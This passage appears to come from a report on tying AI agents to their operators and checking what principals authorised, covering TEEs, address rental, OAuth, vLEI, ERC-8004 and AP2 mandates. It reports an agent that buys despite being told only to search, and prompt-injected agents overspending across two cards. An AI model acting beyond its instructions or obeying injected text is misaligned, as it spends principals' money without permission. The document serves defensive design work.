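If the account of the suspension is right, X silenced the agent without needing its password or key. Anyone can send tokens to a wallet address, so the deposit in the agent's wallet was not evidence that the agent or its developers had endorsed the token.

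### A key that determines the model

TEE_HEE's attestation covered the program but not the language model that chose the words. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, ties the model itself to the key and relies on cryptography instead of protected hardware. Suzuki calls the result cryptographic individuality. The agent's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs, come directly from the private key:

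W = HKDF(*sk*, *tag*)

HKDF is a standard function that expands a secret into a long series of random-looking numbers, and the tag is a fixed label. The same key always gives the same weights. When the agent starts, it publishes a hash of the weights, along with a zero-knowledge proof that shows the weights came from the key without revealing the key. At every later step, the blockchain checks the agent's signature and a proof that the agent used those weights.

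Suzuki ran such an agent on a test version of the Solana blockchain for 2.36 days. The host had to resume the run twice, but the blockchain didn't reject any of the agent's steps until Suzuki substituted different weights. An operator therefore can't replace the model and keep the same identity, as they could with an ordinary signing key. However, the network had only 416 weights, and they were effectively random because they were generated from a key. The weights of the language model behind the importer's agent come from training, so they can't also be the output of this function.

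The design also does little about theft. Suzuki leaves key custody and the operator's behaviour outside the guarantee and concedes that an operator who keeps the key on a single host can halt or seize the agent. An intruder who copies the key from that host can calculate the weights from it and so obtain the whole agent. In Suzuki's tests, agents with different keys diverged and agents with the same key did not, so an observer could not tell a stolen copy from the original by its weights. TEE_HEE had the opposite weakness, since its developers couldn't read the key but an outside company supplied the model's replies.

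### Renting out an address

Many blockchain applications assume that a single person or organisation controls each address. This is already less true when wallet companies or threshold groups control the keys, though they usually act for one customer. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a wallet platform that deliberately breaks the assumption by letting people who don't trust one another share, pool or rent an address.

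A year earlier, the same team had studied online organisations whose members vote with tokens (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023, *DAO Decentralization*). Because the blockchain shows holdings by address, someone with 51 percent of the votes could spread them over many addresses and appear to be many voters. The team also built a working prototype of a secret vote-buying scheme that used TEEs to pay members only if they voted as directed. Liquefaction extends this kind of control from votes to everything a key can sign.

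In Liquefaction, a TEE holds the private key and applies an access policy to each request:

Γ(P, m, st) → {0, 1}

P is the player (the person or program asking for a signature), m is the message to be signed, and st is the current state, which can include the time and a record of who owns what. The TEE signs if the policy returns 1 and refuses if it returns 0. One kind of policy, asset-time segmentation, gives each asset at an address to one player for a set period.

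Suppose the publisher bans a reseller for breaking its licence, and the reseller rents an approved customer's address for a week. The address holds $1,000 in USDC, and its key has never left the TEE. The reseller pays the customer $200 plus a fee by bank transfer. In return, it may spend $200 of the USDC on the publisher's files until midnight on Sunday. The policy for the reseller is:

Γ(reseller, m, st) = 1 if payee(m) = publisher, amount(m) ≤ a and expiry(m) ≤ T, and 0 otherwise

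Here a is the part of the $200 that the reseller has left, and T is the end of the rental. The customer may spend its own $800 as it likes. The TEE would treat the week's requests as follows:

| Day | Player | Message | Relevant state | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Reseller | Pay the publisher $3 | The reseller has $200 left | 1 |
| Wednesday | Customer | Pay a supplier $900 | The customer has $800 | 0 |
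| Thursday | Reseller | Pay a stranger $50 | The reseller has $197 left | 0 |
| Sunday | Reseller | Pay the publisher $3, valid until Tuesday | The rental ends at midnight | 0 |

The last refusal prevents the reseller from collecting a signed payment on Sunday and submitting it after the rental has ended.

On the blockchain, Tuesday's purchase looks like an ordinary payment from an approved customer. The address still belongs to that customer, and the same key signed the payment. The rental agreement and the reseller's request stay inside the TEE, so the blockchain has no direct trace of either. The signature can't identify the reseller, but the publisher might notice that the customer has started buying at unusual hours, and an investigator could try to obtain the bank records.

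People could always share an account by sharing a password, but they had to trust each other. A reseller with a copy of the key could take all $1,000, and a customer with a copy could spend the reseller's $200. The TEE removes both risks, which makes it practical to rent from a stranger. Austgen and colleagues point out that a signer in a multi-signature wallet could offer its key for sale in the same way, so one buyer might control two of the importer's three keys.

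Austgen and colleagues base these guarantees on an idealised TEE, so a flaw in real hardware could expose the key to either side. They also describe a fallback that releases the key. Once a person has the key in readable form, the policy can no longer restrict its use.

### Proofs of complete knowledge

The publisher could exploit that last weakness by approving an address only after the customer proves that it knows the full key. A reseller would then have no assurance that its $200 was safe, because the customer could sign payments without the TEE.

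An ordinary proof of knowledge would not show that the customer itself knows the key. Cryptographers define such a proof through an extractor, a hypothetical procedure that could obtain the secret by interacting with the prover. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) explains that the "prover" may be several parties who each hold a share of the secret, or a trusted execution environment (TEE) that allows only limited use of it. The customer and its TEE could therefore produce the proof together even if the customer had never seen the key.

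A proof of complete knowledge is meant to show that someone can use the secret without restriction. Austgen and colleagues recommend an existing version that relies on a TEE. A program in the TEE gives the key to its user in readable form and attests that it has done so. TEEs can therefore help to rule out the rental, although they also make it possible.

Other versions rely on heavy computation. The prover has to hash a huge number of inputs, and the designers assume that a TEE or a group of share-holders can process only a fraction of them. The prover's ordinary hardware has to process the rest in readable form, and those inputs contain enough information to derive the key. This is demanding even for an honest prover, so earlier papers suggested using outdated Bitcoin mining machines.

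D'Antona and colleagues make the prover calculate the hashes one after another. This particularly slows down a group that shares the key, because its members have to exchange messages as they calculate and can't work on many hashes at once. The proof therefore needs far fewer hashes and could eventually run on standard computers. A variant that also requires a lot of memory is meant to protect better against TEEs.

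Such a requirement would also exclude many honest buyers. The importer couldn't give the proof for its current address, because only the custody company has the key. An agent like TEE_HEE would also fail, because its developers wanted to show that no person knew the key. A publisher that insisted on complete knowledge would require its customers to keep a readable key somewhere, which makes theft easier.

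The proof also doesn't show that only one person knows the key. If the former engineer had copied a key kept on the importer's own server, the engineer and the importer could both produce valid proofs for the same address. The customer could still lend its key to a reseller it trusted. Because the proof contains no name, the publisher wouldn't know whether it came from the importer, the engineer or somebody who had bought the key from one of them.

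## How can an agent be tied to the party that runs it?

A publisher that wants to know the name of the party behind a key has to get it from someone who has checked it. An operator binding is checkable evidence that links an agent, or its key, to the operator responsible for it. Most designs build this binding as a chain of signed statements that starts with an organisation the publisher already trusts and ends at the agent's key.

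### A chain for the purchasing agent

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles in such a chain. An issuer signs claims about a holder, the holder keeps them as a credential, and a verifier checks them. In the coffee purchase, the importer is the holder and the publisher is the verifier.

| Step | In the coffee purchase | What the publisher has to trust |
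|---|---|---|
| Identity check | An issuer looks up the importer in the commercial register and checks that the applicant may represent it | The register and the issuer's care |
| Credential | The issuer signs a statement that links the importer's name to the importer's public key | The issuer's control of its own key, and whoever authorised it to issue |
| Delegation | The importer signs a statement that links its key to the purchasing agent's key until 31 December | The importer's control over who uses the company key |
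| Proof of control | The agent signs a random number that the publisher has just chosen | The custody of the agent's key |
| Status check | The publisher checks each signature and date, and whether the issuer or the importer has revoked anything | Revocation lists that are up to date |

The publisher's software can check the signatures by calculation, but not the entries in the right-hand column. If the issuer accepted a forged company document, every later signature would still be valid.

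The fourth step is necessary because the agent shows its credential to every seller it deals with, and any of them could copy it. But only someone who can use the agent's key can sign a number the publisher chose a second ago.

Even with a complete chain, the publisher in this purchase knows that it is dealing with the importer's agent, but not that the importer is paying. This is because the custody company signs the payment with the importer's payment key, which may not be the key in the delegation. The importer could show that it is paying by listing its payment address in the delegation and having its agreement signed with the payment key.

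The selling side needs another link because a hosting company runs the publisher's agent. A delegation directly from the publisher to the agent would identify the principal but not the operator. Neither chain shows whether anyone permitted a particular purchase, so permission needs a separate record.

Proposals to identify AI agents in this way go back at least to 2024. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Chan and colleagues, who discussed both the value of making agents' activity visible and the loss of privacy that identifying them can cause. In 2025 South and colleagues proposed agent credentials and verifiable delegation chains that extend existing login standards. The privacy debate is much older. In 1985 the cryptographer David Chaum argued that transaction systems could prevent abuse without identifying everyone who used them.

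Current designs differ most in who vouches for the operator:

| Design | Who vouches for the operator | What the publisher learns | How the link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth access tokens | The server that issues the token | Identifiers for an account and an agent | The token expires or the server withdraws it |
| Verifiable LEI | An issuer in the Legal Entity Identifier system | A company's legal identity and a representative's role | The issuer or the company revokes a credential |
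| ERC-8004 | Nobody | An owner's address and the owner's description of the agent | The owner transfers the token |
| Split-knowledge binding | Two Chinese government bodies | That a verified party stands behind the agent | The registry revokes the credential |

### Access tokens that name the agent

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. Suppose the publisher also sells subscriptions, and the importer's procurement manager has an account. The manager approves the agent's request, and an authorisation server issues a token, a short signed text that the agent attaches to its requests. Under RFC 8693, the standard for token exchange, the agent can swap it for a token that names both the manager and the agent. If the purchasing agent then engages a second agent to compare prices, another exchange can add that agent:

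```
{
  "sub": "procurement-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "price-comparison-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) field names the person whose authority the agents are using. The outer "act" (actor) field names the agent acting now, and the inner one names the agent that passed the task on.

This record is the server's account of who delegated to whom. Neither agent has signed it, so an intruder who controls the server could invent the price-comparison agent or leave it out. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (Liu, 2026) therefore proposes an additional list with one record for each delegation. Each record contains the server's attestation and, optionally, limits on what the next agent may do and cryptographic confirmation from whoever delegated the task. Without that confirmation, the publisher still has to trust the server.

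Services also use the subject field differently. McGuinness, in *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens*, points out that it may identify the user who authorised access, a program acting for itself or an AI agent acting for someone else. If the field contains only "purchasing-agent", the publisher can't tell whether the agent is acting for a person. Information about delegation often gets lost when one organisation's server passes a request to another's.

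*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) is another proposal. The request for the manager's consent would identify the specific agent that wants access, and the agent would have to authenticate itself before receiving its token. The manager would then be approving the purchasing agent itself, rather than whatever software the application's developer chose to run.

OAuth works best where the parties already have accounts or their servers already trust each other. The importer found the publisher on the open web, so neither condition holds. A token also provides no more information about a party than the account behind it. If the authorisation server lets anyone register with a free email address, a valid token may be traceable only to that address.

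### Credentials for companies

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is an international code for companies and other legal entities. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system. Its chief executive, Kech (2026), says in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* that more than 3.4 million entities have a code. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) turns the code into a credential that software can check. It can also cover the role of a person or agent acting for the entity.

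Kech explains the difference with an importer much like the one in the coffee purchase. A hardware key can prove that a particular agent is running on a particular device, but not that the agent represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam or that the person who authorised it holds a suitable position there. The vLEI is meant to supply that evidence through a chain back to a verified individual within a verified organisation.

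The chain can survive a change of keys. According to *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026), the vLEI uses KERI, a system in which the holder of an identifier keeps a signed log of key changes. The importer could therefore replace a leaked key and keep its identifier, whereas with an ordinary Ethereum account it would need a new address.

Agents come and go much faster than company representatives. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) expects them to work in groups, on many small tasks and for short periods, so the responsible company would have to issue and revoke credentials often, sometimes on demand. It warns that this may be difficult for systems in which a third party must issue something new at every step. If the importer started 200 short-lived agents a day, an outside issuer could hardly vet each one.

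Kech suggests verifying the organisation and dividing its authority among its agents, instead of giving each agent its own identity. For this purpose, GLEIF proposes Agent Mandate Credentials, which would show whom an agent represents and what authority it has. If the importer can issue these itself, the process is fast, but the publisher then relies on the importer for the last link in the chain. That seems acceptable for attribution, because a company that has signed for an agent will find it hard to disown the agent later, unless someone stole the company's key.

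Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes outside testing of the vLEI in a project run by the Hong Kong innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements with monetary authorities from five countries. The benefits it reports, fewer repeated identity checks when small businesses open accounts or make payments, are claims by GLEIF, which has an interest in wider use of its identifier. They do not show that the vLEI can keep up with thousands of agents. The system also offers little to a private individual who runs a shopping agent at home, since an LEI identifies legal entities.

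### A registry that anyone can join

ERC-8004 is a specification for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, in use since January 2026. Its Identity Registry needs no issuer, so anyone with a blockchain account can register an agent and receive a numbered token that represents it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains by mid-May.

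The simpler first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), gave each agent a number, a blockchain address and a web domain, and left users to check that the domain belonged to the agent. The later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, makes the agent's number a token of the kind people use for digital collectibles. Whoever owns the token owns the registered agent, and can transfer it or let other addresses manage it. The specification calls those addresses "operators", though they need not run the agent.

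If the publisher registered its selling agent, the registry would contain:

- **The agent's identifier**, which combines the blockchain, the registry's address and the agent's number.
- **The owner's address**, which can transfer the token and change the entry.
- **The payment wallet**, which starts out as the owner's address.
- **A link to a registration file**, in which the publisher describes the agent and lists the web addresses where others can reach it.

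To change the payment wallet, the owner submits the new address with a signature from the new wallet. The new wallet signs a typed message like the one in the coffee payment. Contract wallets can instead approve the change through their own code. When the token changes owners, the registry clears the payment wallet, because buyers might otherwise continue to pay the previous owner.

The signature prevents an owner from claiming somebody else's wallet. The news site CryptoSlate says it also protects against an attacker who swaps a reputable agent's payment address. It helps less if the attacker has the owner's key, because the attacker can then name its own wallet and sign with that. The blockchain infrastructure provider Quicknode (2026) warns developers that confusing the owner's address with the agent's wallet is a common source of errors.

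The registry doesn't require a legal name, and proof that the agent controls its listed web domain is optional. The importer could confirm that one address owns the publisher's agent and that the holder of another agreed to receive the agent's payments. It would need outside evidence, such as a vLEI or a statement on the publisher's website, to connect either address to the publisher. The registration file can also list the agent's identities on other blockchains, but nobody verifies those links.

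### Splitting the link between two agencies

The vLEI shows the operator's name to the counterparty, while ERC-8004 may leave it unknown to everyone. Yifan He and colleagues describe a Chinese system intended to keep the name from businesses but make it available to the authorities, a method they call split-knowledge binding. The system was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026, and their account contains no operating data. Yifan He runs a company that helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The co-authors work for government institutions involved in the platform.

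Suppose a self-employed coffee trader runs a purchasing agent on her laptop. Two bodies take part in tying the agent to her. The Ministry of Public Security runs China's national online identity service, and the State Information Center (SIC) is a public institution under the country's economic planning agency.

1. SIC's application sends the trader to the ministry's service, which checks her identity and her face.
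2. The ministry returns a confirmation and a reference number to SIC, but not her name. The number stays the same for her dealings with SIC and is different for every other organisation.
3. SIC gives her a digital identifier. She installs a connector program from SIC on her laptop and registers her agent's public key.
4. SIC issues a credential that links the agent's key to her identifier. It contains neither her name nor the reference number.
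5. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. The service learns that a verified party stands behind the agent, and keeps the proof.

The ministry can match the reference number to the trader's name, and SIC can match it to her agent, but neither knows both the name and the agent. If the agent commits fraud, an authority compels SIC to hand over the number and then compels the ministry to identify the trader, so only that authority learns both.

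A thief who copies one agency's database therefore gets only names or only agents. The protection is weaker against the state, since both agencies belong to it and Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both. He and colleagues acknowledge that no technical control blocks an improper request and that neither agency notifies the person concerned. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to check a complete trace.

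Earlier cryptographic schemes would have required several parties to cooperate before anyone could calculate the name. He and colleagues concede that such a scheme would resist abuse better, but they adopted the two-agency split because the ministry's identity service already worked that way, and replacing it would have meant rebuilding national infrastructure.

The link to the agent can also be imprecise. If the trader's agent starts helpers that use the same connector, they share its key and their signatures look identical. A trace then leads to the trader but can't show which program acted. For a company such as the importer, a different agency checks the business register, and secrecy matters less because much of the information is public.

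### Formal guarantees

These designs rely on institutions or on a public registry. Ramil and colleagues ask what an agent identity system could prove mathematically without a trusted intermediary. Their framework records four things about an agent: its model and version, its measured behaviour, its cryptographic keys, and the owner who delegates authority to it. The proofs rest on six assumptions:

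- Nobody can find two different sets of model weights with the same hash.
- Nobody can forge a signature, in the EUF-CMA sense.
- No two agents have the same identifier.
- At most *f* of the blockchain's *n* computers are faulty, where n ≥ 3f + 1.
- Each identifier comes from the agent's own public key, and verifiers read only entries that the blockchain has made final.
- An authorisation or revocation counts from the moment it becomes final, not from when someone submits it.

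One theorem covers impersonation, but only by attackers who don't have the agent's private key. An attacker who presents the identifier of the importer's agent needs a signature from that agent's key, and forging one would violate the second assumption. An attacker who presents its own identifier can be traced through the registry. The theorem doesn't rule out someone creating thousands of new agents with valid identifiers, which Ramil and colleagues hope registration fees will discourage.

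Another theorem concerns limits on authority. Suppose owner *u* delegates action *p* to agent *x* from time *s* to time *e*. A contract wallet carries out the action at time *t* only if

Own(u, x) ∧ Del(u, x, p, s, e) ∧ s ≤ t ≤ e ∧ ¬Revoked(u, x, p, t)

The party must own the agent and have delegated this action, the time must fall within the agreed period, and no revocation may apply. These checks work only for actions that pass through the wallet. The importer's custody company signs with an ordinary key, so the contract could not stop its payments.

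A revocation can also arrive too late. In the paper's example, large trades wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, and the blockchain takes about 20 blocks to make an entry final. If the owner revokes permission five blocks after the agent submits a trade, the revocation becomes final at block 25 and stops the trade. If the owner waits until block 50, the revocation becomes final only at block 70, when the trade might already have gone through.

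The theorem on swapped models offers a limited guarantee because the framework detects swaps through changes in an agent's behaviour. An agent registers a hash of its model's weights, but outsiders can't inspect the weights to check that the hash still matches. In the example, an agent's response time averages 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, and the system allows a difference of three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds would trigger an alert. A swap that adds only 30 milliseconds wouldn't trigger one unless it also changes something else that the system measures.

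The theorem assumes that the swap pushes some measurement beyond its limit, then concludes that checking that limit will detect the swap. Ramil and colleagues defend this as a conditional guarantee, and the logic is valid. But the publisher would want to know how many real swaps would be noticeable, and the theorem doesn't establish that.

The owner in these proofs is also only an identifier derived from a key. Ramil and colleagues say their system can prove who is liable even if the owner uses a pseudonym, but in that case the proof identifies another key. Someone still has to connect that key to a person or company, and the framework can't make the owner pay more than any collateral they locked up in advance.

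### Nominees, sales and stale credentials

Suppose a fraudster pays a student to pass the identity check and link the fraudster's agent to the student's name. Every signature in the chain is genuine, but a trace leads to the student instead of the fraudster, though an investigator can at least question the student. He et al. expect a black market in verified people, as has happened with other real-name systems. Their design makes each recruit more useful to fraudsters, because a person who has passed the check once can link any number of agents.

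A shell company could have a vLEI, a correct registration and a real signature from its director, while someone else gives the orders. The LEI system records which entities own others, which can help trace a subsidiary to its parent. These records help less if the person in control is a private individual whom the director has promised not to name. With ERC-8004 or a free online account, a fraudster doesn't need a nominee director.

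If the publisher sells its agent through the ERC-8004 registry, the blockchain records when the token moved and to which address. The agent keeps its number and its feedback from earlier customers, although a different company may now run it. A customer that checks only the agent's rating could miss the change. The registry would show no sale if the publisher instead gave the buyer the owner's private key, or handed over the server and kept the token.

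With a vLEI, the publisher would have to revoke the old delegation and the buyer would have to issue a new one. If the publisher forgot to revoke the old one, the agent could still present itself as the publisher's. Selling the whole publishing company would be simpler, because the legal entity would stay the same and the credential would remain correct.

Credentials can also go out of date without a sale, for example if the importer loses its licence or its procurement manager resigns. Services that check only a token's signature and expiry date can accept it after the server has withdrawn it, so operators often use short-lived tokens. In the Chinese system, a revoked credential fails at the next call that requires a fresh proof, but a service that doesn't ask for proof won't detect the revocation. A full check before every small action would slow agents down, so Ramil and colleagues suggest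 saving the result of a check for a short period and having the registry notify verifiers of revocations.

### Changed models and registration platforms

The operator can also change the agent itself. If the importer replaces the model or rewrites the agent's instructions, the vLEI remains valid, as it should, because the importer still runs the agent. But a publisher that trusted the agent because of its past conduct is now dealing with a different model or different instructions.

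An ERC-8004 entry may not reveal the change either. If the registration file is at an ordinary web address, the owner can edit it without updating the blockchain. A hash of the model's weights would not change when someone edits the instructions. If the importer rents its model from an AI company that keeps the weights private, it can't produce such a hash and would need the company to attest to the model, which adds another party for the publisher to trust.

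Platforms that register agents for their customers make ownership harder to interpret. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with Nookplot, one such platform, received 6,975 agent tokens on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. Olas, another project, held 605 tokens in a shared contract, with each token linked to a different service. Anyone who assumed that a token's owner operates the agent would have attributed thousands of agents to Nookplot before the transfers, and might still attribute 605 to Olas that it doesn't necessarily run.

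Login systems can create the same confusion when the token identifies only the platform. A careful platform would list in the token the customer as principal, itself as operator if it runs the agent, and a separate identifier for each agent. The Chinese design avoids part of the problem by assuming that people run agents on devices or cloud accounts they control, but many customers of agent platforms don't run them that way.

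### Official standards in late 2026

Some of the components are already official standards. RFC 8693 defines token exchange, the International Organization for Standardization has standardised the LEI, and the World Wide Web Consortium has published a standard format for verifiable credentials. There is less agreement on how to combine them for agents. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) reports that workshop participants warned of a "traceability crisis" and called for minimum standards that work across platforms, but did not expect the industry to agree on good practice soon.

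Much of the current work consists of drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it. The proposal by Dissanayaka and Senarath expired in February 2026.

A draft on identity chaining, which carries identity and authorisation from one organisation's server to another's, is further along in the standards process. An IETF working group adopted it, and by May it had passed a technical review and was awaiting IETF approval. It would help the importer's server send a token to the publisher's, but by itself it doesn't settle how the token should describe the agent.

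Several proposals address that question. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) is meant to provide a consistent way to show that one party is acting for another. *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026) covers agents to which a user delegates authority and agents that obtain their own authorisation. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions, including evidence of the user's consent. The contributors include employees of Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, so large companies are interested, but these are individual drafts without the IETF's endorsement, as is Hood's proposal to connect the LEI to a protocol for agents.

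A developer building an agent in late 2026 can therefore use established formats for signatures, tokens and credentials, but has to choose among competing ways to describe the agent's operator. Two careful developers could choose differently, and the software each builds might not be able to read the other's descriptions.

### Privacy and accountability

Every identity check can also be used for tracking. If the importer's agent shows the same credential to 40 data sellers, they could compare records and work out which crops the importer plans to buy. The issuer might also learn about the agent's dealings if a seller asks it whether the credential is still valid. He et al. point out that individuals and small businesses have good reason not to reveal their legal identity to every platform an agent visits, because platforms can exploit that information.

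Selective disclosure is the usual way to let the holder of a credential reveal only some of its claims. In one common format, the issuer combines each claim with a random value, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. For example, a food importer can show a publisher the claim "licensed food importer" and its random value. The publisher recalculates that hash and finds it in the signed list, but doesn't learn the importer's name or address from the other hashes.

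However, the issuer's signature remains the same every time, which is why He and colleagues criticise the European Union's planned identity wallets. EU law forbids issuers to track users without permission, but an issuer that obtained a copy of what a user had presented could recognise its own signature. Zero-knowledge proofs can avoid showing the signature, and Ramil and colleagues include them as an optional addition.

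Delegation chains raise a similar choice. Prasad (2026) proposes two modes for OAuth, one that discloses the full chain of agents and one that discloses only part. If the purchasing agent used a specialist agent to find the publisher, the importer might want to keep the specialist's identity confidential. But if the specialist inserted a fraudulent payment address, the publisher's copy of the chain might omit the agent that caused the loss.

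Hiding the principal's name doesn't prevent all tracking. In the Chinese system, an agent uses the same public identifier with every service, so several services can combine their records to build a profile of it. The profile doesn't name the principal, but the agent's behaviour may soon reveal who the principal is, for example if the agent manages a single company's stock or books appointments for one household.

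Selective disclosure also makes it harder to hold people to account. If a publisher bans an unnamed reseller, the same reseller may return the next day with a new agent. Customers can't pool what they know about a dishonest operator if its agents appear unrelated. SIC can cut off all of one person's agents without obtaining that person's name, but it is supposed to do so only when a government agency requests it. He and colleagues have not settled which agencies may make requests or how the person could appeal.

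A fraud victim can find out who ran the agent only by persuading an authority to start a trace. He et al. defend this restriction as necessary to keep names from businesses, because platforms could also use any method that victims could use alone. Few victims would go to that trouble over a three-dollar file, and few authorities would help. The publisher would have much more reason to insist on a name before a sale if it let agents buy on credit.

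## How can a counterparty check what the principal authorised?

A publisher that has verified the purchasing agent's credentials knows that the importer answers for the agent, but not whether the procurement manager wanted this particular file. A checkout can easily confuse three things: a valid credential, which means that the seller's system recognises the agent's token or signature; a standing permission, such as access to the importer's account with the publisher; and permission for this purchase. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange information about permission for a particular purchase.

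### "Search, but do not buy"

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway:

1. Weeks earlier, the user connected the agent to an account at the retailer. That approval still lets the agent obtain access tokens that allow checkout.
2. Today the user types the new instruction. It goes to the company that provides the agent and stays there.
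3. The agent sends the retailer an order with a valid token.
4. The retailer confirms that the token is genuine and covers checkout, and accepts the order.
5. The payment service charges the user.

When the user complains, the retailer can show an order from the user's account, the payment service can show the charge, and the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate. The restriction was lost between the second and third steps, because the token describes what the agent may do in general and has no field for today's task. The user could have granted only search access, but then the agent couldn't have bought anything on days when the user wanted it to.

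Luitel proposes that the provider turn each user request into limits that other companies can enforce. For the shirt, the agent could search for up to 15 minutes, but could not buy anything or give another agent the power to buy. The user would approve the limits, and the provider would sign a record tying them to the account, the agent and the task. Every request the agent sent would include a random task reference, so the retailer could find the record at checkout and block the order.

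This requires companies that may have no contract with one another to use the same kind of record. Luitel reports that the February 2026 draft concept paper from NIST, the US standards agency, deals first with agents inside organisations and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which include most of the agents a retailer encounters.

### Mandates with the user present and absent

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to carry the user's permission to everyone who handles the purchase. It uses mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a principal has allowed an agent to do. Google announced the protocol in September 2025, and the first version covered card payments with the user present. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that version 0.2 added purchases made in the user's absence. The FIDO Alliance,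 an industry body known for its work on passkeys, now develops the protocol.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the principal's permission between two records. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. Either mandate can be open, setting limits for an order the agent has yet to find, or closed, approving one finished order.

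Suppose the user now does want the shirt, but will be asleep when it goes on sale. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, such a purchase works as follows:

1. The shopping agent drafts two open mandates. One lists the acceptable shirts and the retailer, and the other sets a maximum of $30. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the drafts to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. Ordinary code has to run this screen, not a language model. The screen then signs both mandates.
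3. The agent finds a shirt. The retailer sends back the final order, with its own signature.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. Both contain a hash of the retailer's signed order, and each contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
5. The credential provider, typically a digital wallet that holds the user's card details, compares the payment with the limits and releases a payment token for this purchase.
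6. The retailer compares the order with the permitted items and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment and the order belong together.
7. The retailer and the processor each sign a receipt.

If the user is awake, the retailer prepares the order first. The user then sees the actual shirt and price, and the trusted surface signs the closed mandates directly.

| Record | Who signs it if the user is present | Who signs it if the user is absent | Who checks it |
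|---|---|---|---|
| Final order | Merchant | Merchant | Merchant, against its current cart |
| Open mandates | Not needed | Trusted surface, for the user | Merchant for the items; payment companies for the money |
| Closed mandates | Trusted surface, for the user | Agent | Merchant for the items; payment companies for the money |
| Receipts | Merchant and payment processor | Merchant and payment processor | Anyone who examines a later dispute |

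The hashes stop a thief who steals the closed Payment Mandate from using it for a different order. Another agent can't use the open mandates without the first agent's key. In a dispute, an investigator can recalculate the hashes to confirm that the two mandates and two receipts describe the same purchase. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep these records or how anyone would retrieve them.

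Under this system, the instruction "search, but do not buy" needs no record. If the user signs no mandate, the agent has nothing to present and the retailer must refuse the order. This works only at shops that ask for a mandate. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for online checkouts, includes AP2 as an extension that is active only if both the merchant and the agent's platform support it. Where the extension is inactive, the token from weeks ago would still work.

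An open mandate also gives the agent permission to act until it expires. If the user approved a shirt on Monday and changed her mind on Tuesday, the agent could still present Monday's mandate. AP2 therefore recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. The sample mandate in its documentation lasts one hour.

### The available limits

Version 0.2 of AP2 defines a fixed set of limits, which the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes in full. A Checkout Mandate can list permitted merchants and items, with quantities. A Payment Mandate can restrict the payee, the card or account, the amount of each payment, the total budget, the payment date and how often the agent may pay.

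These limits would solve the importer's cocoa problem. With the plain x402 payment, the publisher could not tell that the manager had not authorised the cocoa file. If the manager's mandate listed the coffee price file's product number, the publisher would see that the cocoa file has a different number and refuse the sale.

The $20 daily allowance is harder to express in AP2, because a budget there is a total for the whole mandate, without a period, and the "daily" setting requires purchases to be about a day apart. To allow several $3 purchases a day, the manager would have to sign a new $20 payment mandate every morning. The item list is also a problem, because the agent found the publisher on the open web and the manager can't list the product number of a seller nobody at the importer has heard of. When a request doesn't name a specific product, AP2 lets the merchant bring the user back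 to confirm. This is safe, but it requires the user's attention for a purchase the agent was supposed to make in the user's absence.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a website or in a message hijacks an agent. Their threat model therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. By their own analysis, a hijacked agent might choose the worst of the permitted shirts, but the retailer and the payment companies would still reject anything outside the limits. This protection depends on the retailer and the payment companies doing their checks.

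Budgets are the weakest part, because someone has to add up the payments. Suppose a $20 mandate permits two cards from different companies, and a hijacked agent makes a $15 payment with each at the same moment. Each company sees a valid mandate and a payment below the limit. AP2's threat model makes the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent responsible for avoiding this, but that portion is the language model, which an attacker can hijack. As a safeguard, AP2's documentation suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before it is signed with the agent's key. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to.

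### The card networks' schemes

EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has drafted a framework for agent payments that is open for comment until 30 September 2026. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where payment companies could register, look up and update a consumer's permission. EMVCo concentrates on recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and events after the sale, where a signature alone doesn't show how much of the permission is left. In the two-card example, the second company would find that only $5 remained. EMVCo describes the draft as a basis for possible specifications.

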